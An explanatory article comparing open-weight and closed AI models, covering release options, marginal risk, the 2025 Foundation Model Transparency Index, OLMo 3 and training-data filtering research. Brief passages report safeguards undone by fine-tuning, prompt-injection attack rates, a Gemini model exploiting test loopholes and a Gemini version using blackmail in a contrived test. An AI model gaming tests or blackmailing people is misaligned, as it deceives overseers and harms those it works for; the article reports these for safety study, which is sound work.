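# Open and proprietary AI models compared: transparency, accountability and the pace of safety research

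## What open and closed release mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, code or other output. Its answers depend on its weights, the long lists of numbers that training adjusts until the output comes close to what the developer wants. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed (or proprietary) model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model through a website, an app or a connection to their own software. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

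Open and closed models are both widely used. According to the OECD's *AI openness*, open-weight models made up more than half of the general-purpose models on the market in 2025. They also trail closed models by less than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead on prominent tests. This gap is called the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match performance that a closed model has already reached.

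### What a developer can release

Weights are only one part of a model, and a developer can publish or withhold each part separately. The OECD article sorts the parts into code, documentation and data. Training code produces the model, inference code runs the finished model and evaluation code tests it. Documentation includes the system card, which is the developer's own report on the model's capabilities, tests and risks. Data means the training text, the test questions and, in the OECD's scheme, the weights.

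The weights matter most to anyone who wants to use a model, because they are the result of training, which is the expensive part. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, calculated that training Llama 2, a family of open-weight models from Meta, would cost around $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours of graphics-chip time at $1.80 an hour. Bengio and colleagues put the cost for the leading models of 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars. Users who download open weights get the product of that spending for free, but they can't tell from the weights alone what text the developer trained on or how the developer filtered it.

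A developer can also keep all these files private and still let people use the model. Hosted access means users reach the model only through a particular app or website. An API is an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model on someone else's computers, so a company can build the model into its own products.

### From internal use to fully open

Bengio and colleagues arrange these possibilities in seven steps, starting with the most closed. In the first four, the developer keeps control of the weights. The first is a model that the developer uses only internally, such as Google's Flamingo. The second is hosted access, as with the image generator Midjourney v7, and the third is access through an API, as with Anthropic's Claude 4. The fourth also lets API customers fine-tune the model, as with OpenAI's GPT-5. Fine-tuning means training the finished model further on a smaller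 set of examples to change its behaviour.

At the next step, the developer makes the weights public. The review's examples are Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, and a more recent one is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, also came with its data and code, under a licence that limits their use. A fully open model comes with weights, training data, training code and documentation, without such limits. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, are examples. Most of the examples in this section date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have overtaken several of them, but the steps are the same.

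| Step | Query | Fine-tune | Inspect internals | Rerun an old version | Trace an output to training data | Developer can monitor, patch, withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hosted access | In the app | No | No | While the developer offers it | No | Yes |
| API | Yes | No | No | While the developer offers it | No | Yes |
| API with fine-tuning | Yes | By the developer's methods | No | While the developer offers it | No | Yes |
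| Open weights | Yes | Yes, subject to licence | Yes | Yes, from a saved copy | No | Not on downloaded copies |
| Weights, data and code, with use limits | Yes | Within the licence | Yes | Yes | Possible | Not on downloaded copies |
| Fully open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible | Not on downloaded copies |

Two of these columns matter a good deal to scientists but hardly at all to ordinary customers. An experiment on a closed model can become impossible to repeat because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, developers regularly retire these models. Some research also needs the training data, which a release of weights doesn't include. Researchers have to compare a model with its data to find out whether it copies a bias or makes it worse, and whether it scored highly on a test only because the questions were in its training data.

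The "inspect internals" column separates black-box from white-box access. With black-box access, a tester sees a model's inputs and outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also read the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and can change the weights to see what happens. Most interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model arrives at its output, needs white-box access.

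Open weights also help with safety testing. A tester who asks a model for something dangerous and gets a refusal has learned little about what the model could do, since somebody else may find a better way to ask. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats black-box results as a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. Testers get closer to an upper bound when they fine-tune the weights for the harmful task, as an attacker would, and measure again. (The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models and so has a stake in how people judge them.) This testing doesn't strictly require publication, since a developer can give a few auditors full access to an otherwise closed model, but the developer then chooses the auditors.

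### Why "open source" is usually the wrong name

People often call any downloadable model "open source". The term comes from software, and the Open Source Initiative, which approves open source software licences, extended it to AI in its Open Source AI Definition (2024). Under the definition, users must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes.

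The freedom to modify a system is of little use without the materials to do it, so the developer must also supply the weights, the complete code that trained and runs the system, and what the definition calls data information. This is an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Anyone who releases only weights and wants to call them "open source weights" must also publish the code and data information behind them.

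Most open-weight models do not meet the Open Source AI Definition. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models come with inference code but no training code, and under restrictive licence conditions. Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, according to the answers that the Open Source Initiative published with *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. BLOOM and two others would probably have passed with different licences. The organisation says these results are not certifications, and all of the models are now old.

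The definition does not require developers to publish all of their training data, and this is contested. Critics argue that nobody can fully reproduce or check a model without all of it. The Open Source Initiative replies that requiring full publication would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, because developers cannot lawfully share much of the data they can lawfully train on, such as medical records. The definition instead requires them to share what they can, say where to obtain data that others can get for themselves, and describe the rest in detail. This standard is looser than "fully open" in the last row of the table, because part of the data can stay private.

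These terms have practical consequences. The EU's AI Act, for example, partly exempts open models from its obligations. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, argues that "open source" often overstates how transparent a release is. A reader may well take the phrase to mean that outsiders know what went into the model, when they have only its trained weights.

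### What the developer gives up

A company that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, block a request, close an abuser's account, fix a flaw for every user at once and take the model offline. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this with the copies that other people run.

The loss is clearest in the safeguards, the measures a developer takes against misuse. Some are trained into the model, so that it refuses certain requests. Others, such as filters that screen questions and answers, are run by whoever hosts the model, and a person who downloads the weights can leave them out. The refusals come with the weights, but Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid them. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them by accident. Patches are also a problem, because a corrected version helps only the people who install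 it, and every product built on the old version keeps the flaw.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) observed in its 2024 report on open weights that users also get round the safeguards of closed models, with cleverly worded requests or by fine-tuning over an API. Developers of open-weight models also keep some influence over their use. Very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands are more effective than against someone running a model on a laptop, and companies that specialise in hosting models know which ones they host.

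Tse and colleagues note that the owner of a closed model can open it later, but nobody can close an open-weight model again. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete a file, which will stop many casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that sends data directly between users' computers and leaves no central copy to remove. Licences are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence forbade it.

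*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore argues that what a developer does before release matters more. One option is a staged release, in which the developer first gives access to a few vetted users and widens it later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai widened access and offered an API. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

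The asymmetry is a good argument for care, but it does not by itself justify never publishing, because delay keeps the model from people who would have studied or used it. A closed model also stays closed only as long as its owner can protect its weights. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that current security would hold against the most capable attackers. A thief would have the weights without any of the preparation that goes into a deliberate release.

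### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the usual tool for assessing how much danger an open release adds. Kapoor and colleagues define it as the additional risk to society from an open model compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or some other reference point. A model that only repeats biological facts already on Wikipedia has no marginal risk in that respect, even if those facts are alarming.

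The difficulty is choosing a baseline, because the same model can add a lot or a little depending on what it is compared with. In an invented example, testers give beginners a set of problems that someone planning a biological attack would have to solve. The beginners solve 20 per cent with web search alone, 30 per cent with a closed model and its safeguards, 38 per cent with the best open-weight model already available, and 40 per cent with a new open-weight model. The new model therefore adds 20 percentage points over web search, 10 over the closed model and 2 over the existing open-weight model.

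Which of them is right depends on the decision. A developer asking whether withholding this one model would protect anyone should look at the 2 points, because attackers can get the other 38 per cent whatever the developer does. A government that wants to know how much danger AI has added to the world should look at the 20 points. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeds what closed models, other technologies and already published weights make possible. By that rule, only the 2 points would count here.

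Small increments can add up, however. If five releases in a row are each 2 points worse than the one before, the total is 10 points, yet each of the five developers could truthfully call its own contribution minor. The OECD article calls this the "boiling frog" effect. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of AI companies' safety policies, found them inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already out. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how some policies go further and let a company lower its own protections once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. NTIA favours marginal analysis but warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

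Researchers have argued about marginal risk more than they have measured it. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. In their own preliminary assessment, the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws, where attackers and defenders had long had similar tools. It was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person. Those assessments date from early 2024, and the one on software flaws is now dated, since Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks. Developers have started to make their own comparisons. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains how OpenAI compared its 2025 gpt-oss models with both open-weight and closed models. Still, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight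 AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open weights add to that from closed models.

### The case for each side

Bengio and colleagues present the cases for and against open weights without recommending a policy. One argument in favour is that people who could never afford to train a leading model can study one, adapt it to a neglected language or a specialised job, and run it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. When more people examine a model, someone is also more likely to find its flaws, though this is not guaranteed.

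When a model's weights are open, a malicious user can remove the safeguards and work unobserved, and the developer cannot recall the model or ensure that a fix reaches everyone. Most users will never try to misuse the model, so the worry is about the few who are determined to.

The two sides disagree less about these facts than about how dangerous a given model is. For a model too weak to do serious harm, the review allows that the benefits may outweigh the added risk, and the argument gets harder as models get stronger. That makes it difficult to settle in general, and more useful to ask the same things of each release:

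1. What does the developer disclose? Published weights are no promise of published data, and a closed model can come with thorough documentation.
2. Who tests the model, with black-box or white-box access, and who chose them?
3. Who can correct a fault, and does the correction reach the people who already use the model?
4. Who answers for harm? When somebody modifies an open-weight model and does damage with it, Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be accountable.
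5. What research becomes possible that was not possible before?
6. How do rivals react: do they publish more, hold more back, or relax their own safeguards?

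## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: what developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they tell the public about their main models. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, and large language models are the best-known kind. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run the index. Readers can use it to check fairly directly whether developers who publish weights also disclose more about everything else.

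The third and latest edition dates from December 2025. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, still treated it as current in October 2026. The edition covers models that are now old, such as Claude 4, o3 and Llama 4, so the patterns across companies are more useful than any one company's rank.

### How the scoring works

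*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, with one point for each yes. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and cost. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

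Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and a sample answer. To earn one of the points, a developer must measure and publish the overlap between its training data and the tests it reports. None of the 13 companies earned it. Some other points are easier to earn. If a company lacks a figure because a supplier holds it, the company can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier, so a point doesn't always mean that the public learned the figure.

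The team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team wrote reports on six more companies from public documents, using an AI agent to help with the search. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, did not reply.

Two team members scored every indicator separately. They agreed 89.4 per cent of the time and settled the other 138 cases by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond, and the clarifications and corrections that followed raised the average score by almost 10 points. The paper also discloses the team's ties to the industry. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, according to the paper. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, which sells access to open models.

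### The results

The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

| Company and model | Weights | Main customers | Who wrote the report | Score | Points for risks and safeguards (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | Businesses | Company | 95 | 9 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Closed | Businesses | Company | 72 | 4 |
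| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open | Businesses | Company | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | Both | Index team | 46 | 7 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Both | Company | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Closed | Businesses | Company | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | Both | Company | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Both | Index team | 32 | 2 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | Consumers | Company | 31 | 1 |
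| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | Both | Index team | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Closed | Both | Index team | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney, V7 | Closed | Consumers | Index team | 14 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | Both | Index team | 14 | 0 |

The totals for DeepSeek and Alibaba come from the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The other totals come from the paper by Wan and colleagues. In one passage they give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit their published average. The last column converts their percentages for risks and for safeguards back into points.

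Companies disclosed least about how they made their models. They averaged 9 of the 34 upstream points, and Midjourney and Mistral got none. IBM got all 34. It was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for others to reproduce it. It was also the only one, even among the five with open weights, to release code for both training and running its model.

Anthropic withheld information on 27 indicators, calling it proprietary. Google argued that precise figures on computing power, combined with other details, would reveal trade secrets and might help attackers. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. They still think disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about transparency, because IBM operates in the same industry and disclosed nearly everything.

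That comparison is slightly generous to IBM, because a company with a small model has less to lose by publishing how it was built. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, a small fraction of what the leading models cost. Wan and colleagues note that the developers thought to use the most computing power are the most secretive about how much they use.

### Do open developers disclose more?

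On average, the five developers with open weights scored higher on the index than the eight closed ones, both overall and in all three domains (upstream, model and downstream). The gap was largest upstream. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness correlates with transparency but doesn't guarantee it. With so few companies, though, the result depends heavily on the choice of average.

The five open developers scored 95, 66, 32, 31 and 26, for a mean of 50. The eight closed developers scored 72, 46, 41, 39, 35, 18, 14 and 14, for a mean of 34.9. However, the closed developers had the higher median, at 37 compared with 32 for the open developers.

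| Companies included | Open mean | Closed mean | Open median | Closed median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 50.0 | 34.9 | 32 | 37 |
| Without IBM | 38.8 | 34.9 | 31.5 | 37 |
| Without IBM and Writer | 38.8 | 29.6 | 31.5 | 35 |

Without IBM, the highest-scoring open developer, the open group's lead in the mean shrinks from 15 points to 4. That comparison is a bit unfair because it keeps Writer, the highest-scoring closed developer, and without both companies the lead is 9 points. The closed developers have the higher median in every row. The open group's higher mean therefore comes from one or two unusually forthcoming companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, probably the three best-known open developers of 2025, all finished in the bottom half.

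Part of the open developers' lead also comes from what the index scores. A company earns a point for publishing its weights, and anyone who downloads them can see the model's size and much of its design. On the four indicators that cover such basic facts, the open developers averaged 3.2 points and the closed ones 0.5. With IBM excluded, the open developers lead by 4 points, and nearly all of that comes from these four indicators and the point for open weights.

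A developer's type of customer seems to matter more than whether it releases its model weights. Companies that sell mainly to businesses, including IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 68 points, against 30 for those that serve both markets and about 23 for the two consumer companies. Among the other nine companies, the three open developers averaged 29.7, about the same as the six closed ones, at 28. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, and so wants to know about its training data and tests.

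The seven companies that wrote their own reports also scored higher, averaging 54 points, while the other six averaged 25. A company can include facts in its own report that outsiders could not have found, such as how it organises its staff. Companies that refuse to write one may also be more secretive in general. However, this difference in who wrote the reports doesn't explain much of the gap between open and closed developers. Three of the five open developers wrote their own reports, as did four of the eight closed ones, and the open developers had the higher mean both among companies that wrote their own and among those that didn't.

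### Why the scores fell

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, revised 36 and kept only 9 unchanged. The scoring also became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a loose description of what its model can do, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

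The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered for the first time and averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only about 6 points, and IBM's and Writer's scores rose. So roughly 11 points of the 17-point drop come from the change of companies, and some of the other 6 probably come from the stricter questions.

Some companies did disclose less, and Meta is the clearest case. Its score fell from 60 to 31, with losses in all three domains. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's summary, notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. For Llama 2, Meta had listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it wanted the model to avoid, but it published nothing similar for Llama 4. It also stopped disclosing how many chips it had used for training, though it still named the type. Meta became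 much less transparent even though both models had open weights. It has since replaced Llama with a new line of models.

Mistral fell further, by 37 points, and its main model did switch from open weights (Mistral 7B, in the 2024 edition) to closed (Medium 3, in 2025). It lost all 15 of its upstream points. Closed developers slipped as well. OpenAI lost 14 points, and Google published its documentation for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers complained.

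Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, avoid the problem of changing questions by applying the same 24 indicators from the 2025 index, all about the main stage of training, to 41 releases of different ages. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.2 points out of 24. The other 14, which include the fully open OLMo models, also came with training code, and with data or enough information to reproduce it. They averaged 16.1, partly because some of the indicators cover code and data.

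Scores fell from one release to the next in the same family in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. DeepSeek's first three releases each scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. The lowest score was for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has a technical report from 2026. A lower score doesn't prove that a company hid anything. The company may have kept its old methods and neglected to say so, but someone studying the new model can't tell whether it did.

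The missing information is usually about data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data that the Open Source AI Definition requires. Mozilla campaigns for open source software and so has a stake in the question, but Islam and Zaman also found no open-weight release with enough detail to reproduce the data.

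### What developers publish about safety tests

Developers of closed models usually report their safety tests in a system card. Developers of open-weight models tend to report theirs, if at all, in a technical report or on a model card, the short description that accompanies the downloadable files.

The open developers' lead almost disappears in this part of the index, shown in the last column of the results table. They averaged 3.6 points out of 10, and the closed developers averaged 3.4. Without IBM, the open average drops to 2.3. Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep their weights private, earned 7 points each, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba earned a combined 3.

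Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. All but AI21 Labs also published evidence on how well their safeguards work. DeepSeek earned its two points by listing the risks it had considered and the safeguards it had added, without reporting what it found.

IBM's report for the index is a good example of disclosure from an open developer. It gives a Granite model's scores for seven kinds of harm, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information, where higher is better. IBM was also the only company to publish the code and prompts that others would need to repeat a risk test, so readers of Anthropic's or OpenAI's system cards more or less have to trust the numbers.

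System cards can also become less detailed from one model to the next. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 explained how staff and automated systems detect abuse, and how the company warns, suspends and bans users. Wan and colleagues found much less about this in the o3 card, which mentions that the model can refuse to make an image if the request may break the rules.

Documentation for open-weight models has not improved much since. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* looked for five kinds of safeguard in developers' documents and found sparse reporting on most of them. None of the technical reports it examined described a staged release, which makes Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 look unusual. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often consist of general warnings, such as that a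 model "may generate harmful content". Many leave out how the developer tested the model and what went wrong. The amount of safety information in a card depends more on who made the model than on how many people use it, so even a very popular model can come with almost none.

Outsiders can run the missing tests themselves on open-weight models, so the omissions arguably matter less there. But outsiders have to find the time and money, and they start after the model is in circulation. They also can't find out what the developer knew when it decided to release the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers stay silent about risks because good capability results help sell a model, while publishing its risks may expose them to lawsuits.

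### Disclosure is not safety

The index measures what companies publish, so a company gets the same point for publishing bad test results as for publishing good ones. All points count equally. Publishing terms of use, which earned every company a point, adds as much to the total as publishing a full set of risk tests.

A company's transparency score also depends on which models are scored and which questions are asked. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for. Apertus 70B, a fully open Swiss model, came first with 38 points out of 42. Eight models tied for third place with 31 points, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and two small Llama 3.2 models from Meta. Meta and OpenAI look far more transparent on this benchmark than in the index, which scores only one flagship model per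 company.

Tests of behaviour can rank models differently again. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how models behave under attack. One test covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model has to process. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 2.3 per cent of cases against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Open-weight models generally did worse on this test. Yet a year earlier Google had earned only 3 of the 10 points for disclosing an older model's risks and safeguards. Closed models also did badly on some tests. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of cases on a test of whether models exploit loopholes instead of doing the task.

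Gray Swan has commercial ties of its own, since it tests models privately for AI companies and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps full control over the findings. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, recommend reporting capability, behaviour under attack and disclosure separately, since a combined score would hide cases like that of Google, which disclosed little about its safety work and later did well on a safety test.

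## OLMo 3: what open training data adds

Companies disclose less about training data than about almost anything else, even when they publish a model's weights. OLMo 3 is an exception. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released this family of language models in late 2025 along with the data, code and records from every stage of training. Outsiders can therefore run experiments on these models that they can't run on most open-weight models.

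### What Ai2 published

OLMo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (also called weights). The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 trained the models in stages, each with its own data, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Stage | Main material | Tokens used in training | Larger pool Ai2 chose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, scientific papers, code | Up to 5.9 trillion | 9 trillion |
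| Midtraining | Maths, code, questions and answers | 100 billion | 2 trillion |
| Long-context training | Long documents, many of them scientific | 50 or 100 billion, by model size | 640 billion |

Ai2 published both the text it used and the larger pools it selected from, so other researchers can select differently and see what changes. These three stages produce a base model, which can continue a piece of text but isn't yet a good assistant. Ai2 then trained it on worked examples, on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It published those datasets too. One finished version, Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers, while another, Instruct, answers directly.

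The release also includes the code for cleaning the data, training the models and testing them, along with training logs and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. By comparing checkpoints, a researcher can see roughly when a model gained an ability and which data it was training on at the time. According to VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning*, the models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification.

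Unlike Ai2, Alibaba published neither the training data nor the base model for its open-weight model of the same size, Qwen 3 32B. Missing training data can make the results of reinforcement learning research hard to explain. For example, Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments on open-weight models in which meaningless rewards raised test scores as much as real ones did. A likely explanation is that the models had already seen the test questions during training, but outsiders can't confirm this without the data. For a research version of OLMo 3 called RL-Zero, Ai2 checked the reinforcement learning problems against the earlier training data and removed the overlap.

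Ai2 has extended the OLMo family but doesn't seem to have released an OLMo 4 by the end of November 2026. OLMo 3.1, released in December 2025, consists of the 32-billion-parameter Think model with three more weeks of reinforcement learning and an Instruct model of the same size. In March 2026 Ai2 (2026) introduced OLMo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with a different design. It matched OLMo 3 on a general knowledge test after training on 49 per cent fewer tokens.

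Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes the newest release, a set of five small research models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight graphics chips, so a university lab could plausibly repeat it.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

OLMoTrace compares a model's answer with everything the model was trained on and shows where the same words appear. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for earlier OLMo models, one of which had 3.2 billion training documents. In one of their examples, a model wrote, "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace processes such an answer in five steps.

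1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, and keeps only the longest version of each match. If the whole phrase about the Space Needle appears, the tool ignores the shorter match "built for the 1962". A match can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. It discards the dull matches. For each stretch, the tool multiplies together how common each token is in the training data. Long or unusual stretches have the lowest products, and the tool keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens in the answer. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the tests, would keep 23.
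3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining stretch, choosing at random if there are more. For the Space Needle phrase, it found ten.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and combines excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording fits the user's question and the model's whole answer, then highlights the best matches most strongly.

The user can then open a document, read the text around the match and often follow a link to the original web page. If the page is from a reliable source, the claim about the Space Needle is more believable.

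Reading trillions of tokens for each answer would make the first step too slow, so Liu and colleagues prepare an index that sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To check the answer from a given word onwards, the tool looks up where that text would fall in the sorted list. The longest match must be next to that place, so one lookup is enough. The tool does this for every starting point at once. The first three steps took about 4.5 seconds on average.

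A match does not prove that the document caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn users against reading it that way. At least ten documents contain the Space Needle phrase, and many others presumably give the same fact in different words. If Ai2 had left out any one of them, the model would probably have written the same sentence. To prove causation, researchers would have to retrain the model without the passage and see whether the answer changed.

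OLMoTrace can also miss a passage that mattered. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The code still did the same thing, but each new name broke the word-for-word match. On excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below another method on a 100-point measure of how highly each method ranked the true source.

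In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied what teaches a model to reason about people's beliefs and feelings. They sorted a sample of OLMo 3's pretraining data into 576 combinations of topic and format, then estimated mathematically how much each one helped or hurt on four tests. They checked the estimates with unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget something. Conversational writing about relationships between people had an outsized influence, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*. The method gives better evidence of causation than a text match, but it measures the influence of kinds of writing and can't explain a particular sentence in the model's output.

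### Deep Ignorance: filtering out dangerous knowledge

Open training data also helps with one of the main safety problems of open weights, which is that fine-tuning can easily undo a model's refusals. Developers usually add these refusals after the model has learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it works better to keep that material out of the training data from the start. Testing this requires training models from scratch that differ only in their training data.

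The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered data and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for the others. The strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. It removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of those in a shorter final stage, including a good deal of harmless biology. A milder version used a small language model to select which suspect documents to keep in the final stage, reducing removals there to 4.96 per cent. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

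The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46 per cent on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that didn't show the model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they showed no clear loss of general ability outside biology.

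More importantly, when the team tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats, the models substantially resisted for up to 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, the best of the older defences, which trains a model to scramble its own internal processing of harmful material.

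O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps isn't many in absolute terms, because someone who can run a hundred can usually run more. They think good data would be harder to get than computing time. Their models were also weak for their size and hadn't been trained as chatbots, and the tests measured knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a project. The experiment doesn't rule out that a stronger model might infer missing facts from the information it retains.

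The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. The researchers point out that a person with such a tool could often find the information without the model, which makes this gap somewhat less worrying. Adding circuit breaking helped against supplied information, but no defence withstood supplied information combined with fine-tuning.

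The other gap is behaviour that doesn't depend on specific facts. Earlier experiments that filtered out toxic text had mixed results, and some filtered models were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found something similar in later training at Google DeepMind. In a contrived test, a version of Gemini used blackmail. Deleting certain training examples didn't stop this, but having a different model write the answers in those examples did. Engels and Nanda used OLMo's published training materials for comparison, so even a closed developer benefited from them.

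Developers of leading models can do this kind of filtering themselves, and several said by 2025 that they had. O'Brien and colleagues found that none said precisely what it had removed or how it had checked the result.

### Stanford HAI's case for open data

In August 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies published a letter warning the US government against premature restrictions on open-weight models. In Stanford HAI's reply, *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), the institute's director, James Landay, shares the companies' instinct but thinks they ask for too little. He argues that releasing a model's weights without its training data, which he calls "open distribution", lets outsiders use the model but not find out why it behaves as it does.

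Stanford HAI wants developers to meet the top level of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires them to release code, tools and either the training data or a description of it detailed enough to audit. Landay says anything less rules out whole areas of research, such as how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions. He adds that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, came from published research that other scientists could study and improve.

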